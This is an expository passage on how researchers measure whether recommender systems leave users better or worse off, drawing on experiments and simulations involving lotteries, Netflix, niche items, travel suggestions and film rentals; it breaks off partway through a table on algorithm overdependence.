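Researchers can sometimes calculate which option is better, most clearly when the choice involves money. Suppose two health-insurance plans cover the same treatments at the same hospitals, but one costs $600 more a year and reduces the patient's share of medical bills by at most $500. The more expensive plan leaves the patient at least $100 worse off however ill they get, so advice that moves them to the cheaper one is worth at least $100 a year, before accounting for any difference in effort. Most pairs of plans are harder to compare. Generous cover can be a sensible purchase even if it looks like a waste of money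 after a healthy year, so judging the advice requires estimating the person's likely medical costs and how much they dislike risk.

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, applied this approach to recommenders, using lotteries as the products. Each lottery paid $0, $5 or $10, with probabilities that participants could see. Before choosing, participants said how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a 50% chance of $10. Their answer showed how they felt about risk, and two algorithms used it to rank lotteries for them.

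One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other, the platform algorithm, subtracted each lottery's average payout from that value, as a company might favour products that earn it more. Suppose a cautious person is equally happy with a guaranteed $5 and a risky lottery that pays $6 on average. The platform algorithm ranks the guaranteed $5 first because it costs $1 less on average to pay out.

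The analysis covers 284 people, who made ten choices with each algorithm. With the platform algorithm, they chose lotteries that paid 70 cents less on average than with the other. After accounting for their attitudes to risk, Schleef estimates that they were 57 cents worse off per choice. Both algorithms had the same information about each participant, so the difference came from the algorithms' objectives.

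Participants then had $1 that they could spend on improving their chances of getting one of the algorithms for ten more rounds. On average they bid 14 cents for the better one. But people who had gained more from it did not reliably bid more. Each extra dollar of gain per choice went with an increase of only about 8 cents in the bid, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. (Schleef's draft from earlier in 2026 put the increase at 15 cents.)

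This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it may seem. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, and only one of the ten rounds could count towards a participant's pay. With a difference of 70 cents per choice, the dollar bought about 35 cents on average. Someone who wanted only to maximise their earnings would therefore have bid nothing, however much the better algorithm had helped them. The bids are therefore a very poor measure of how much each person had gained, and a service cannot assume that people will pay the most for its most valuable recommendations.

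Even here, we only partly know which choice was better. The average payout is known, but the 57 cents depends on a single question about risk and an assumed formula. If these had captured people's preferences perfectly, participants should always have picked the top lottery on the better algorithm's list, but they did so 44.6% of the time. They may have made mistakes, or the ranking may not have matched what they wanted. The experiment also compares two recommenders without a group choosing from an unranked list, so it does not measure the gain over unaided choice.

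Experiments like this can also show when an average hides gains for some people and losses for others. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) reports one in which the researchers knew what each product was worth to each type of buyer. When buyers had different tastes, an average rating from all of them could leave average earnings unchanged while some types of buyer earned more and others less. Early reviewers' tastes also influenced what later buyers chose. Algorithmic recommendations raised average earnings in this setting.

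What these experiments gain in certainty they lose in range. Nobody can calculate the right film for a Friday evening.

### Asking people afterwards

The most direct way to tell is to ask people whether they are glad of their choice. Their answers can reflect things that prices and hours don't measure, such as whether they kept thinking about a film for weeks. Reimers and colleagues cite a British survey in which 38% of people said they had regretted buying an item of clothing in the past year, and 16% said the same of an electronic product.

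A rating of what someone chose can't show the gain by itself, because the gain is the difference between two choices. A user who watches clip C may accurately rate it 6 out of 10 without knowing that film A would have been an 8. People also can't regret missing something they never heard of, and on Steam the missed games accounted for most of the benefit of full information. A service can address this by running a trial, asking everyone in it how their evening went, and comparing the average for users who were offered the suggestion, including those who turned it down, with the average for users who weren't.

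People's answers also depend on when they are asked. Right after a thriller, they may still be excited, and a month later they may have forgotten most of it. Displayed ratings can also sway their answers, as in the 2003 study of film ratings. And people may regret a good choice because of bad luck. Someone who books a beach holiday and gets a week of rain may well regret it, even if it was the best choice given the forecast.

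Missing answers are often the largest problem. The Steam users owned almost 1.7 million games but had reviewed only 59,139, or about 3.5%. Of those reviews, 12.5% were negative. If people who leave reviews are typical, users regret about one game in eight. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0.4% to 97%, depending on how users felt about the games they didn't review. A larger log does not narrow that range. Surveying a small random sample of users and following up with those who do not reply would narrow it far more than collecting another million voluntary reviews.

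### Is it paternalist to look beyond the choice itself?

Any measure of benefit other than the user's own choice lets someone else overrule that choice. A service that decides clips are worth only 6 to someone who watches them every evening may be wrong, or may be using the user's welfare as an excuse to promote its own films. The user is an adult who has not asked for help in spending the evening well.

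Anwar and colleagues reply that the conflict is inside the user. Part of the user wants the clip and another part wants to have watched the film, and any recommender has to serve one of them. They compare their approach to libertarian paternalism, the idea that institutions may guide people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. But they deny that their approach is paternalist, because it adds no values that the user lacks. They also predict that users would always pick their system over one based on engagement, and suggest letting users choose between the two at the start.

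No ranking is neutral. A service has to put something at the top of the screen, and ranking by clicks favours the user's impulsive side just as ranking by considered preference favours the considered side. But this doesn't establish that the considered side should win. The person who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* may have liked the idea of being someone who watches it, and may have enjoyed four months of comedies more. The prediction about what users would pick follows from the model, and nobody has tested it. The bids in Schleef's experiment suggest that people prefer the better system on average, but not by much and not always.

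A user's later judgement is better informed, because someone who has just watched a clip knows more about it than when they pressed play. It is also their own judgement, so it doesn't involve an outsider's values. This test works well for choices that people make repeatedly and consistently regret, but less well when they have nothing to compare the choice with or when the recommender has since changed their tastes.

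How much the objection matters also depends on how the service uses its measure. If it ranks clips lower because users tend to regret them, a user who really wants one can still search for it, so a mistake wastes only a few seconds. Removing the clips would leave that user unable to watch them there at all, so the service would need much better evidence that users are better off without them.

Often the user has already said what they want. The pantry's owner had decided to keep a few small bags of Doritos in the house. Ordering large bags overrides that decision, but so would ordering none. If the pantry let its owner set the limit and ordered within it, it would be following a standard the owner chose rather than what the owner eats.

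## When does a more accurate recommender help users more?

A more accurate recommender often helps users more, and in some cases ranking items by predicted acceptance gives the same order as ranking them by the gain.

### When the two rankings agree

Suppose a reader wants something for a train journey, and an app can suggest one novel. If they turn it down, they read the newspaper, as they would have done without the app. They would not have come across any of the candidate novels alone, and each suggestion takes the same effort to consider. Let *a* be the probability that they accept a novel when the app suggests it, and *d* how much better off it leaves them than the newspaper. The gain from suggesting it is then

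G = a × d

If *d* is positive and the same for every candidate, the novel with the highest *a* also has the highest G. The two rankings therefore agree when the user would not find any of the candidates without help and every accepted item improves on the fallback by the same amount.

The more accurate suggestion can help less if the reader might find one of the novels without help. Suppose the newspaper is worth 0 and any of the novels is worth 2. The reader has a 60% chance of picking up their favourite author's new book unprompted, so an average journey is worth 1.2. Suggesting that book raises the chance to 70% and the average to 1.4, a gain of 0.2. The reader would accept a novel by an unknown author only 30% of the time, whatever they would otherwise have read. Suggesting that novel raises the average to 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.44, a gain of 0.24. The unknown author's novel therefore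 helps slightly more, although the reader is less than half as likely to accept it.

The rankings can also disagree if some novels improve the journey more than others. If the reader has heard of neither of two novels, a novel they accept 40% of the time that improves the journey by 1 has a gain of 0.4, while a novel they accept 20% of the time that improves it by 3 has a gain of 0.6. If every candidate is worse than the newspaper by the same amount, ranking by acceptance puts the most harmful suggestion first, because the reader is most likely to accept it.

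The improvements do not have to be equal, however. A novel that the reader is twice as likely to accept still has the larger gain unless the other would improve the journey at least twice as much. Across a whole catalogue, the chance of acceptance can easily vary a hundredfold, because most people have no interest in most items. The enjoyment of accepted items probably varies much less. Predicted acceptance is therefore a good way to discard most of a catalogue, but it is less reliable for ordering the last few candidates, which the user is about equally likely to accept.

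The condition is about what people accept when a service recommends it, not what they choose unprompted. If a user would never find an item alone, the service has to learn from people's responses to earlier suggestions, or from similar users who did find it.

### Do likely choosers respond most to a suggestion?

Predictions of unprompted behaviour can still show where a suggestion would have the most effect. In *The Amenability Framework*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) ask who should get an advertisement or reminder when nobody can estimate its effect on each person. In their model, a person acts when their inclination passes a threshold, and the prompt adds a fixed amount to that inclination. They compare prompting someone to pushing them into a swimming pool, which takes less force if they are standing near the edge.

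Under their assumptions about how inclinations vary, a fixed push multiplies everyone's odds of acting by the same factor. If the push doubles the odds, the effects are as follows.

| Chance of acting unprompted | Chance when prompted | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 41% | 58.2% | 17.2 |
| 70% | 82.4% | 12.4 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |

Responsiveness to a prompt rises with a person's chance of acting unprompted until that chance reaches about 41%, then falls. Ranking people by their unprompted chance therefore gives the correct order of uplift as long as everyone's chance is below about 41%.

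The result is about ranking people for one prompt, but similar reasoning applies to ranking items for one person if a recommendation raises every item's appeal equally. On any evening, a subscriber is unlikely to watch any one of several thousand titles, so most of a streaming catalogue is on the side of the peak where ranking by prediction and ranking by uplift give the same order. The exceptions are titles the user is already waiting for, such as the next season of a favourite series.

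Choosing people from the wrong end of a ranking can be worse than choosing them at random. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analyses an experiment on reminding students to renew their financial aid. Reminding only the half of students who were least likely to file would have raised the filing rate from 36.5% to about 38.5%. That is less than a third of the increase from reminding everyone, while reminding a random half would have achieved about half of it. Presumably many of the least likely students were too unlikely to file for a reminder to matter.

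Predictions also have a practical advantage, because small effects take very large experiments to measure. Fernández-Loría and Loría cite an advertising campaign that might influence only 200 or 300 people in every 100,000. They compare a noisy estimate of the effect with a more precise prediction of something related to it. Let ρ be the correlation between the related quantity and the true effect. Let the variation in the related quantity be λ times as large as the noise in its estimate, and the variation in the effect only 1/λ times as large as the noise in its own. The prediction then tracks the true effect better whenever

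λ × ρ > 1

If λ is 2, any correlation above 0.5 is enough. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) likewise concludes that predicting outcomes can work better than estimating effects when outcomes and effects are correlated and the effects are small.

This depends on the push being roughly the same for everyone, or at least stronger for people who are already more interested. It also concerns only uplift, not whether the changed choice is better for the person.

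### Simulating a worse recommender at Netflix

Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra to watch a title, so researchers cannot use prices to measure how much they want it. Zielnicki and colleagues instead used a structural demand model, a set of equations describing how people choose. Researchers fit the equations to recorded choices, then use them to simulate conditions that never occurred, such as a different recommender.

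In their model, a user watches at most one title a day. The appeal of each title is

appeal = match with the user's tastes + recommendation bonus + chance

In the model, the user watches the most appealing title, or nothing if that appeals more. The model infers what titles have in common from who watches them, not from labels such as genre, and each user's tastes from their viewing history. A title's appeal gets a bonus only if Netflix recommends it to that user, and the size of the bonus depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large banner, the top 25 places or the top 100.

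The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million US users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. The main difficulty was separating taste from the bonus, because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. To do this, the researchers used the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations so that it can learn from the results.

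The researchers checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films, and fewer from the rest. The researchers then measured where the viewing went. For example, if the demoted titles lost 100 plays and a comedy gained 5, the comedy's diversion ratio was 5%. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones and accounted for about 73% of the variation (R² = 0.73). The model therefore predicts fairly well how viewing moves between titles when recommendations change.

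Zielnicki and colleagues then simulated replacing the current recommender with three simpler ones. One of these, matrix factorisation, resembles what Netflix used a decade earlier. It describes each user and title with a short list of numbers and recommends titles whose numbers match the user's.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
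| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the probability that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles take most of the viewing. Matrix factorisation recovers 8 of the 12 percentage points lost with the popularity list, so even this older form of personalisation is worth a good deal to the company. The 4% may overstate how much recommenders improved over a decade, because the researchers did not tune their version of the older method. But they expect all three figures to be too low, because users would trust a worse recommender less.

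Even with random recommendations, 84% of engagement remains. Yet in their 2026 study of Netflix, Aridor and colleagues estimate that about 80% of viewing hours come from recommendations. The contrast is another sign that where a play started is a poor guide to what caused it, although the two figures measure different things and random lists are still recommendations.

### How much of the viewing did recommendations cause?

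People are much more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues split this difference into three parts.

| Part | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | How much likelier the chosen users were to watch the title without a recommendation | 51.3% |
| Exposure | How much a recommendation would raise viewing by an average user | 6.8% |
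| Targeting | How much more it raises viewing by the chosen users than by average users | 41.9% |

Selection reflects choices that needed no recommendation. Exposure and targeting together, 48.7% of the difference, reflect choices that the recommendation changed.

The researchers estimate that a recommendation triples an average user's chance of watching a title. If, say, 1 in 1,000 average users would watch it on a given day without a recommendation, 3 in 1,000 would watch it with one. The percentages in the table then imply that about 16 in 1,000 of the chosen users would watch it without a recommendation and about 30 with one. So slightly more than half of the chosen users' plays of the title would have happened anyway, compared with at least three-quarters of clicks in the Amazon estimate. Some of the remaining plays will have replaced plays of other titles, so not all of them are extra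 viewing.

With matrix factorisation, the three parts are about equal, and with random recommendations, almost all of the difference comes from exposure. Targeting contributes more with the current recommender than with either of these, which is good evidence that better prediction is valuable. Targeting matters most for moderately popular titles, because the biggest hits appeal to almost everyone and the most obscure titles may be too niche to target well.

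The model partly assumes this result, though. It gives a title the same bonus for every user, like the fixed push in the pool. A recommendation therefore automatically has more effect on people already inclined to watch the title, as long as few of them would watch it on any given day. Suppose two users are equally keen on a series, but one checks for new episodes every week and the other would notice them only on the home page. The model predicts the same response to a recommendation from both. The experiment tested how viewing moves between titles, not whether users differ in this way.

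Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the recommendations' value to users, but they expect that people who stay subscribed longer are better off.

### Two months of improvements

Aridor and colleagues measured how improvements to Netflix's recommender affected 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix made. Both groups had recommendations throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of two months of improvements, not the value of having a recommender.

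| Outcome | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | +0.57% |
| Concentration of viewing | −1.2% |

The updated system recommended the most popular 5% of titles less often and the next 45% more often, with little change for the less popular half of the catalogue. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to how much data each title generates. When a recommender can't predict who would like a less popular title, it recommends popular titles instead, and better algorithms need less data to make that prediction.

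Users found more titles that they finished or liked, which suggests that at least some of them benefited. The average title they played was about as good as before, or slightly worse. The shares of plays that got a thumbs-up or lasted 30 minutes fell a little, but the shares lasting 15 and 45 minutes did not change detectably. The small declines may only be due to the extra viewing, because people usually start with the titles they like best.

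The increase in total viewing is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because in the model the bonus for a recommended title can lead users to pick something they like less. Suppose the bonus is again 3 and watching nothing is worth 0. The old system recommends a hit to two users, and the improved system recommends each user's favourite.

| | Worth of the hit | Worth of the favourite | Old system | Improved system |
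|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 4 | 6 | Watches the hit (7 beats 6) | Watches the favourite |
| Second user | −5 | −1 | Watches nothing | Watches the favourite (2 beats 0) |

The first user is 2 points better off, but engagement does not change, because they were going to watch something anyway. The second user watches more and ends up 1 point worse off than if they had watched nothing. In general, all the extra engagement in the model comes from titles that are worth less to the user than watching nothing, because anyone with a title worth more was already watching something.

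The second user is better off after all if the bonus represents effort saved. The model also assumes that users consider every title even without a recommendation. In a catalogue of thousands, some people presumably watch nothing because they never find a title they would enjoy, and extra viewing can benefit them. Viewing hours alone don't show whether the extra viewing a service produces benefits its users.

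### Popular films and niche fans

Better personalisation at Netflix raised engagement and moved viewing away from the hits. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) prove in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that a platform can also maximise engagement by recommending only popular items, which leaves its users considerably worse off.

On each visit in their model, the platform recommends two items and the user takes one or neither. We can set the average worth of a popular item to 1 for everybody. Niche items are worth −1 to most people, but a small fraction *p* of users love them and value them at (1 − p)/p. Taking neither is worth 0 on average, and all these values vary by chance from visit to visit. If the two recommended items have average worths V₁ and V₂, then

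probability of taking an item = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) ÷ (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

expected utility = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

Suppose 10% of users are niche fans, so niche items are worth 9 to them. The platform does not yet know who they are.

| Recommendation | Users | Probability of taking an item | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | Everyone | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One of each | Niche fans (10%) | Nearly 100% | 9.00 |
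| One of each | Others (90%) | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| One of each | Average of all users | 78.0% | 2.17 |

Recommending two popular items produces more engagement, but recommending one of each kind produces about 16% more utility. Users in the model find neither kind of item without the platform, so the agreement condition fails only because some accepted items are worth much more than others. An accepted item worth 9 adds the same amount to engagement as one worth 1.

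A patient platform has a reason to show niche items even if it cares only about engagement, because people's choices reveal who the fans are. Showing one of each lowers engagement by 6.5 percentage points on the first visit. After that, fans take an item almost every time, which raises average engagement by about 1.6 points per visit. If one trial were enough to identify the fans, the platform would make up the loss within five more visits. But Besbes and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of patience, always recommending popular items maximises engagement if fans are rare enough.

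Their alternative starts by showing one popular item and one niche item, and after every choice it updates its estimate of the probability that the user is a niche fan. If the estimate falls below its starting value, the policy switches to two popular items. When niche fans are very rare and the platform cares only about the current visit, this lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. If each visit counts 99% as much as the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%. The policy never measures utility directly, but it needs to know how tastes are distributed. A simpler version doesn't need that knowledge. It shows a mixture for a fixed period, then whichever kind the user chose more often, and it gave similar results in simulations where few people liked niche items.

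How much users benefit depends on the assumption that fans value niche items more when fans are rarer. A niche item is worth 99 to each fan if 1% of users are fans, and 999 if 0.1% are. If we instead keep the value at 9 and make fans 1% of users, identifying all of them perfectly would raise average utility by only about 4%, compared with about 50% under the original assumption. Engagement and utility would still conflict, but the conflict would reduce utility much less.

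Better prediction can still help users under the theorem. A platform that knew who the fans were would recommend niche items to them, which would raise both engagement and utility. The problem arises when a platform ranks items by what it currently expects people to take and so never collects the data that would correct those expectations. This helps explain why popularity lists did so badly in the Netflix simulation. Netflix already has its users' viewing histories, and with a hundred places to fill, it can try an unfamiliar title and lose little.

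### Should welfare be part of the training?

Most machine-learning systems learn by maximising the share of predictions that are correct. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, point out that this involves a judgement about welfare, because it treats every correct prediction as equally valuable. No model is right about everyone, so choosing a model also means choosing who gets accurate predictions. Suppose one model is right about 90 users who each benefit by 1, and another is right about 10 different users who each benefit by 20. The second model produces a total benefit of 200, more than twice the first model's 90, even though it is far less accurate.

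Rosenfeld and Xu propose weighting predictions by how much they benefit each user, then extending the objective to cover limited resources and the choices users make in response. But people have a reason to exaggerate how much they would benefit. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) suggests holding an auction before training to find out what accurate predictions are worth to people, then training the model to maximise the total benefit. Only the people in the auction would pay, and later users would get the predictions free.

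Weighting accuracy in this way still doesn't measure the gain. Rosenfeld and Xu set causal effects aside for now, so their weighted accuracy would give full credit for predicting a valuable choice the user was about to make anyway.

Rosenfeld and Xu also consider the objection that developers could train for accuracy alone and take welfare into account later, when they use the predictions. They reply that research on fairness has shown the need to build social goals into training. But the objection has since become harder to dismiss, because *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that adjusting predictions after training worked better in two tests. One test involved detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm. Developers often give missed cases a larger penalty during training, in this test 99 times as large.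 The resulting model did worse, even when judged by those same penalties, than a model trained with equal penalties whose predictions the researchers adjusted afterwards. The adjustment can be as simple as flagging every X-ray with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia, because above that level 99 times the chance of disease exceeds the chance of health. The second test, on a standard set of images, had the same result.

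Autor and colleagues explain that unequal penalties affect what a model learns as well as what it decides. A large penalty for missed cases inflates all of the model's predictions of pneumonia. Telling doubtful cases apart then reduces the total penalty by less, so training does less to improve the model's ability to do so.

Two image-classification tests support keeping prediction and decision separate, though they can't establish that this is right for recommenders. A service could predict what a user will accept, what they would choose unaided and how well off each choice would leave them, and then use the formula for the gain to decide what to recommend. Accuracy would remain the right goal for each prediction. But a service that predicts only clicks can't make up for the missing predictions by adjusting its scores afterwards.

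## When does a recommendation leave people worse off than none?

A recommendation that the user ignores costs them at most a little time. For the gain to fall far below zero, the user has to follow the suggestion and end up with something worse than their unaided choice. Clip C did this through temptation, but it can also happen in other ways:

- The user likes the item, but getting to it costs more than the extra enjoyment is worth.
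- A prominent item keeps the user from finding a better one.
- The user could tell that another option is better, but trusts the system over their own judgement.
- The seller earns more from an item that suits the user badly.

### The restaurant across town

Someone who dislikes a recommended film can stop watching after ten minutes. Someone who drives across town to a disappointing restaurant can't get the time or the petrol back. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, therefore measure the net utility of an outing:

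net utility = benefit of the activity − cost of travel + chance

The cost of travel combines money and time, weighted by how much the traveller minds each. An hour of travel counts as half the traveller's hourly wage, or about $14.40 for someone who earns $60,000 a year.

Suppose a meal at a restaurant across town is worth 9 to a user and the drive subtracts 4, for a net utility of 5. A meal at the café round the corner is worth 6, but getting there subtracts just 0.5, for a net utility of 5.5. If the user would have gone to the café without a recommendation, sending them to the restaurant leaves them 0.5 worse off. They may still give the restaurant five stars, because the meal was better.

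Uğurel and Yabe propose two filters to catch such suggestions. Either one removes candidates before the system ranks the rest as usual. If no candidate passes, the system recommends nothing.

The probability filter keeps a suggestion only if its chance of having a net utility of at least zero reaches a threshold, α. Suppose the system estimates a net utility of 0.2, with a typical error of 0.4. The chance is then about 69%, which passes a threshold of 0.6. If the typical error is 1, the chance is only 58% and the suggestion fails. If the threshold is below 0.5, say 0.3, the filter can pass suggestions estimated to be worse than staying at home, and it passes more of them when the system has less information about the user.

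The regret filter keeps a suggestion only if its expected regret is below a ceiling, ε:

regret = net utility of the best option − net utility of the suggestion

The paper describes the best option as the one the user would have chosen independently, but its formula uses the best of all available activities, and its simulation uses the best of the system's own candidates. The probability filter compares the suggestion with a net utility of zero, so neither filter compares it with the user's unaided choice.

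The filter can therefore block a recommendation that would help someone or allow one that would leave them worse off. Suppose the ceiling on regret is 0.94 and the system could recommend a museum worth 0.5. If its best candidate is worth 1.5, the museum's regret is 1.0 and the filter blocks it, even for someone who would otherwise have gone to a park worth 0.2. If the best candidate is worth 1.2, the regret is 0.7 and the filter allows the museum, even for someone who would otherwise have gone to a park worth 0.9.

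A system that can estimate regret could simply recommend the candidate with the highest estimated net utility. Uğurel and Yabe test this only with a system that knows everyone's preferences perfectly.

### 250 simulated travellers

Uğurel and Yabe simulated 250 people, or agents, in a city of 18 by 18 blocks so that they could see each choice both with and without a suggestion. Each day, every agent drives to work and then chooses one of seven leisure activities, such as a café, a gym or live music. The recommender suggests a place for that activity. Agents are more likely to accept the suggestion if they trust such platforms, and less likely if they like to decide for themselves. Those who decline pick their own place.

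The two standard recommenders are modelled on commercial ones. One, based on Google Maps, weighs prominence, relevance and distance. The other uses ratings, the number of reviews and popularity, but not distance. The recommenders learned from agents' feedback for 59 days, and the results are averages over five runs, measured on day 60.

| Policy | Average net utility | Trips with net utility below zero | Agents worse off | Agents better off |
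|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | – | – |
| Standard recommendations | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Probability filter, α = 0.3 | 0.214 | 25.6% | 31.4% | 50.4% |
| Probability filter, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Regret filter, ε = 0.94 | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The last two columns compare each agent's trip with the same agent's trip in a matched run without recommendations. Standard recommendations harmed almost as many agents as they helped. Those they harmed lost 0.387 on average, about ten times the average gain of 0.037. An ordinary trial would have shown the average gain but not the harm.

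Even the small gain is uncertain, because it is smaller than the variation between runs in the average with standard recommendations (a standard deviation of 0.053). The regret filter's gain of 0.190 is far larger than the variation between runs.

A system with perfect knowledge of agents' preferences still harmed 27.8% of them. Uğurel and Yabe explain that it ranks places by how well they suit the agent, but doesn't account for congestion or for what the agent would have chosen instead. The roads may be busy because other agents are following suggestions too.

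Chance probably contributes as well. Suppose a suggestion is worth 0.1 more on average than the unaided choice, but luck typically shifts the value of any outing by 0.3 in either direction. The suggestion will then turn out worse about 41% of the time, even though it was worth making. The share of agents harmed therefore includes some who received good suggestions.

Some of the paper's claims do not match its own figures. It says the filters reduced the share of agents harmed by roughly 30%. The best filter reduced it from 39.7% to 31.3%, a fall of 21%, and only perfect knowledge achieved 30%. The paper also says the filters closed about two-thirds of the gap between standard recommendations and perfect knowledge, but the table implies 53% at best. (The regret filter's 0.242 is 64% of 0.377, which may be where the two-thirds came from.)

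The breakdown by type of agent has a similar problem. Some types look for the best option, for example, while others take the first acceptable one or repeat their last choice. The paper reports that perfect knowledge raised net utility by 0.263 for the type that gained most. But the average gain across all agents was 0.325. An average can't be higher than its highest part, so the two figures can't both be right if they cover the same trips.

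In the breakdown, standard recommendations lowered the average net utility of agents who look for the best option. The direction of this result is still plausible, because people who already choose well have the least to gain from a suggestion and the most to lose.

Researchers can simulate the same day with and without recommendations, which can show that a recommender with a positive average effect could still harm many of its users. The simulation can't show how many real people this happens to, because Uğurel and Yabe based their agents on research into travel and personality but did not check them against the behaviour of individual travellers. The model's design also explains part of the filters' success. Its agents lose utility by travelling, and the filters estimate this loss with the same formula the model uses, while the standard rankings take little account of it.

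Uğurel and Yabe changed 35 settings one at a time, and the order of the policies stayed the same in 34 cases. The exception was doubling the system's uncertainty about users, which lowered the regret filter's average to 0.065, below the standard system's 0.083. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact values of most settings. But the tests all use the same basic model of how people decide, so a trial with real users would be a better test.

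### How often should a recommender abstain?

The filters worked partly by withholding suggestions. The regret filter made none on 45% of occasions and the stricter probability filter made none on 62%, compared with 33% for the standard system. Uğurel and Yabe write the average welfare of users as

average welfare = p × μ + (1 − p) × U₀

Here p is the chance that the system recommends something, μ is average welfare when it does, and U₀ is average unaided welfare. Subtracting U₀ from both sides leaves the gain:

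gain = p × (μ − U₀)

A stricter filter tends to raise μ, because the remaining suggestions are better, but it lowers p. In an invented example, a service ranks 100 evenings by how much its suggestion would add to the user's unaided choice, then decides how many of those evenings will get a suggestion.

| Evenings with a suggestion | Average value of the 20 just added | Average value of all suggestions made | Gain per evening, over all 100 |
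|---|---|---|---|
| Best 20 | +1.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Best 40 | +0.6 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Best 60 | +0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Best 80 | −0.3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| All 100 | −1.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The service does best by making suggestions on 60 evenings. If it always fills the slot, the harmful suggestions cancel out all the good done by the others. If it stops at 20, its suggestions are excellent on average, but users miss almost half of the possible gain. Judging a service by the average quality of the suggestions it makes will therefore lead to too few suggestions.

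The general rule is to recommend an item whenever the user's expected welfare is higher with the suggestion than without it, allowing for the chance that they turn it down. At the best threshold, a suggestion that only just passes leaves the user's expected welfare the same as no suggestion would.

In the simulation, recommendations helped agents less when the system was too cautious or not cautious enough. Average net utility rose as α increased to 0.3, levelled off, peaked at 0.6 and then fell. At 0.9 and above, the system recommended nothing, so agents chose unaided. The best regret ceiling was lenient, set at the 95th percentile of the regret expected from standard suggestions. Stricter ceilings blocked too many suggestions that would have helped.

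Uğurel and Yabe also claim to prove that a single best threshold always lies between the two extremes, provided that the unfiltered system beats unaided choice on average. The peaks they report at 0.3 and 0.6 differ so little that the difference could be noise, so they don't necessarily contradict this. A more serious problem is that the condition is too weak. A system whose every suggestion improves on the unaided choice meets it, yet any abstention would lose something, so the best filter is none. Abstention helps only if the system can identify at least some of its harmful suggestions.

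A single threshold for everyone is also too crude, because a suggestion has to be better to help someone who chooses well alone. A suggestion worth 0.3 helps someone whose evening would otherwise have been worth 0.1, but harms someone whose evening would have been worth 0.5.

### The best place on the screen

A recommendation can also do harm by leading someone away from a better choice. Suppose a viewer would pay up to €5 for a film that costs €3 to rent, and up to €5.50 for another that costs €5. The first film would leave them €2 better off and the second only 50 cents. But the service earns €1 on the first and €2 on the second, so it puts the second at the top. Renting the second film leaves the viewer €1.50 worse off if they would otherwise have found the first, but 50 cents better off if they would otherwise have watched nothing.

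*Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of a film's position at a telecommunications company that rents films through its customers' televisions. The experiment covered more than 600,000 households for about half a year. Each month, every household saw a new row of 15 films, chosen and ordered at random. Randomly chosen households paid the usual prices, and the rest paid about 25% less.

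Households were less sensitive to price when a film was in one of the first two places in a row. Among subscribers to the standard package, a price 1% higher reduced sales by about 0.69% in those places and 0.76% further along the row. The difference is small and based on only 2,238 rentals. It came mainly from popular, highly rated and recent films, so a good position did not make people accept a higher price for every film. It also appeared mainly in the first four months. Zhang and colleagues suggest that households learned to tell which of the prominent films were good.

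The researchers then used these estimates to simulate different orderings of 15 films for each of 1,000 random sets. The most profitable order gave consumers 8.4% less surplus on average than the order that was best for them, and 28.7% less in the worst case. The order that was best for consumers would have cost the company 7.2% of its profit.

But the most profitable order left consumers about as well off as lists ranked by sales, by ratings or by the viewer's preferred genre. A company that replaced its bestseller list with a profit-maximising one might therefore get no complaints, even though customers would still be missing the better order, which they have never seen.

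These simulations compare recommenders with each other, so they do not show whether any of them left viewers worse off than no recommendations would have. The surplus estimates also depend heavily on how researchers treat prices far above any they tested, because when demand responds this little to price, the model implies that some people would pay enormous sums for a film.

### Trusting the system over one's own judgement

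The harm is easiest to see when one product is plainly worse than another. *Algorithm Overdependence* (Banker and Khetani, 2019) reports five experiments on whether people still choose the worse product when an algorithm recommends it.

In the first, 157 people chose between six portable chargers. Some were inferior, identical to another charger except that they cost more or held less charge. Participants answered questions about their habits, supposedly so that an algorithm could personalise its recommendations. In fact, the researchers decided at random whether to recommend good chargers, inferior ones or none.

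| Recommendation | Share who chose an inferior charger |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| Good chargers | 8.3% |
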